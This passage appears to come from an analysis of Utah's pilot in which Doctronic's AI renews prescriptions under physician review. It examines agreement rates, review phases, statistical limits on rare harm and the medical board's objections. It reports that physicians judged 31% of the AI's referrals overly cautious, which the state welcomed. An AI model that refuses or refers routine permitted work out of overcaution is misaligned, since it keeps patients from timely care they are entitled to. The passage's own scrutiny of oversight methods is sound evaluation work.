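GDPval measured agreement between graders across a wider range of professions, including lawyers, accountants, financial analysts and nurses. Graders compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and chose the better one. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. That gap is small partly because the experts' own agreement is modest. Choosing the better of two reports involves taste, so experts should agree more often on whether a report contains a serious error. But if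 the physicians disagreed on 29% of the shop's cases, settling the disagreements would raise their bill from $33,000 to about $37,300.

### Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how expert review works in a real rollout. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules so that a company such as Doctronic, the health technology company that owns the system, can test its product under supervision.

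The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks the patient whether the drug still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to a physician. The system covers about 190 drugs and may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

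The evidence before launch came from treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%.

### The phases in the signed agreement

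The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still has "draft" in its title, but all three parties signed it in October 2025. It sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by licensed physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every AI decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
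| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described phase two as a 10% sample. The signed text supports neither press account, although the office's director may amend the plan in writing.

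The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 per class would mean reviewing more than 2,000 renewals before the system could act alone in all of them. With 250 patients in total, each renewing one prescription, there would be little more than one patient for each drug on the list, and most drugs would enter phase two after two reviews at most.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The state must therefore decide what counts as good enough after it has seen the results. A company that judged a new version of its agent this way could easily talk itself into approving it.

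Doctronic also promised that a model judge would review every patient interaction. The company could test that judge cheaply against the physicians' reviews from phase one by counting how many of the physicians' objections the judge had also raised.

### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed these cases. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure from 91% to 97%.

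The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and called 31% overly cautious. The policy office wrote that in a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

These percentages can be combined into a table for 100 typical requests, if an overly cautious referral means that the physician would have renewed the prescription:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
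|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI refers the case | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Overall agreement is 85%, with a kappa of about 0.61. More importantly, the AI recommended renewal for 6.5 of the 25.8 requests that the first physician would have held back (middle column). This rate of one in four can't be inferred from the 91% figure.

Some of those holds were probably too strict, since the second physician approved about two thirds of the held renewals. The AI's share of missed holds drops to about one in ten if we count only the renewals that neither physician approved. But that figure depends on a second review that could only change the result in the AI's favour.

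### Second opinions on disagreements only

The published results mention a second review only for cases in which the first physician disagreed with the AI. That review can reverse the rejection of a recommendation, but a second physician could also have rejected some of the 91% that the first accepted.

If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, at least one would approve 99.2% of them, but both would approve only 82.8%. The two Utah physicians' decisions were not independent, because a case that troubles one is likely to trouble the other. Still, the 97% figure is the share of renewals that at least one of them approved. The share that both approved is unknown, but it can't be higher than 91%.

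The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison would be useful if pairs of physicians had graded a random sample of requests. If the pairs came only from disputed cases, physicians would seem to disagree with each other far more than they do, which would make the AI look good by comparison.

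### Who reviewed, and what they could see

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews in the first five months. The company can expand only if they agree with its product, though they may still have been scrupulous. They were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, which makes the anchoring described earlier more likely. The American College of Physicians raises the same concern, which it calls automation bias, and argues that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently.

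The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician might not know about it. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public materials don't show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They concluded that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Reviewers have the same problem, because they can question a missing blood test but can't know what it would have shown. A fair check would give an independent physician the patient's full record and hide the AI's recommendation until the physician had decided.

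### What 250 patients can reveal

Even perfect reviewers could say little about rare harm after 250 patients. If none of the 250 came to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would still be 1.2% by the rule of three, or 12 in every thousand patients. If there were still no harm by the end of phase two, after 1,250 patients in all, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Both limits hold only if later patients resemble the early ones and any harm has already appeared. A patient who stays on the wrong dose of a thyroid drug may not feel the effects for months.

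The results also describe only the version of the system that physicians reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how many referrals physicians found too cautious. This would save patients time, but the extra approvals would be the least certain ones, because they would come from cases that the old version sent to a physician. The earlier agreement rate wouldn't cover them. A tuned system needs new reviews, especially of the requests that it used to refer and now approves.

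Phase three would be more informative if the state sampled by risk. The list of permitted drugs includes vitamins and allergy eye drops as well as blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat. Reviewing 5% of all renewals would take up much of the physicians' time with ones that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. The state could instead ask for review of 2% of renewals for low-risk drugs and 30% for high-risk ones, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

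### The figures from October

On 22 October 2026, the radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% in the May results. The two figures probably have different denominators, because people may have abandoned a request, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list.

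Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If the 13 came from about 600 renewals, the rate is 2.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.3% to 3.7%. That is close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the May results. These cases are also the most reliably identified failures in the data, since two people confirmed each one.

Doctronic has said there were no adverse events. But in phase one, a physician reads every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the record reflects how safe the AI and the physicians are together. In phase two, the pharmacy would get the prescription before a physician reads it. At a rate of 2.2%, a thousand renewals would include about 22 that two physicians would have stopped.

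The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in November 2026, which suggests the state extended the agreement.

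### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It said patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

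The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician approved every renewal in phase one. Physicians also analysed each disagreement with the AI and scored the risk it posed. The officials invited the board to examine the agreement rates and referrals with them, and kept the power to change or cancel the pilot.

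The reply addresses the board's worry about phase one better than its worry about what follows. The present arrangement is fairly safe because a physician approves each renewal, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can remove that approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with a status report from about three months after launch, rates the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Like the second opinions, these ratings don't cover errors that the physician and the AI both missed.

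The two sides also hold the AI to different standards. The board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time, while Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise considers what information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription, to help decide whether to require access to patients' health records. If ordinary renewals are often careless, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be safer than current practice and still fall short of the board's standard. The state could settle much of this by mixing doctors' ordinary renewals into the sample and having reviewers grade them all without knowing which were the AI's.

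### The independent review

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a March commentary, reports that the pilot began with no plan for outsiders to check the results. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board. Its slides also mention stricter requirements on health records and the removal of one drug from the list. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are doing the review.

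If each volunteer gives five hours and spends ten minutes on a case, together they can make 300 readings, worth about $11,500 at the rate used above. Less is known about the renewals that a Doctronic physician accepted than about the disputed cases, which are the most interesting but which other physicians have already read twice. The volunteers could start with a random 150 of the accepted renewals, with two of them reading each case. If they found no errors, the error rate among accepted renewals could still be as high as 2%.

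Regular review would also be expensive compared with what patients pay. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which according to Medical Economics covers the identity check and the retrieval of records. At $38 a reading, reviewing each request in phase one costs far more than the fee. Even in phase three, reviewing 5–10% of renewals would cost $1.90 to $3.80 per renewal, averaged over all renewals. If a physician needed only two minutes per review, this would fall to between 40 and 80 cents, but the physician would have little time to notice a missing blood test.
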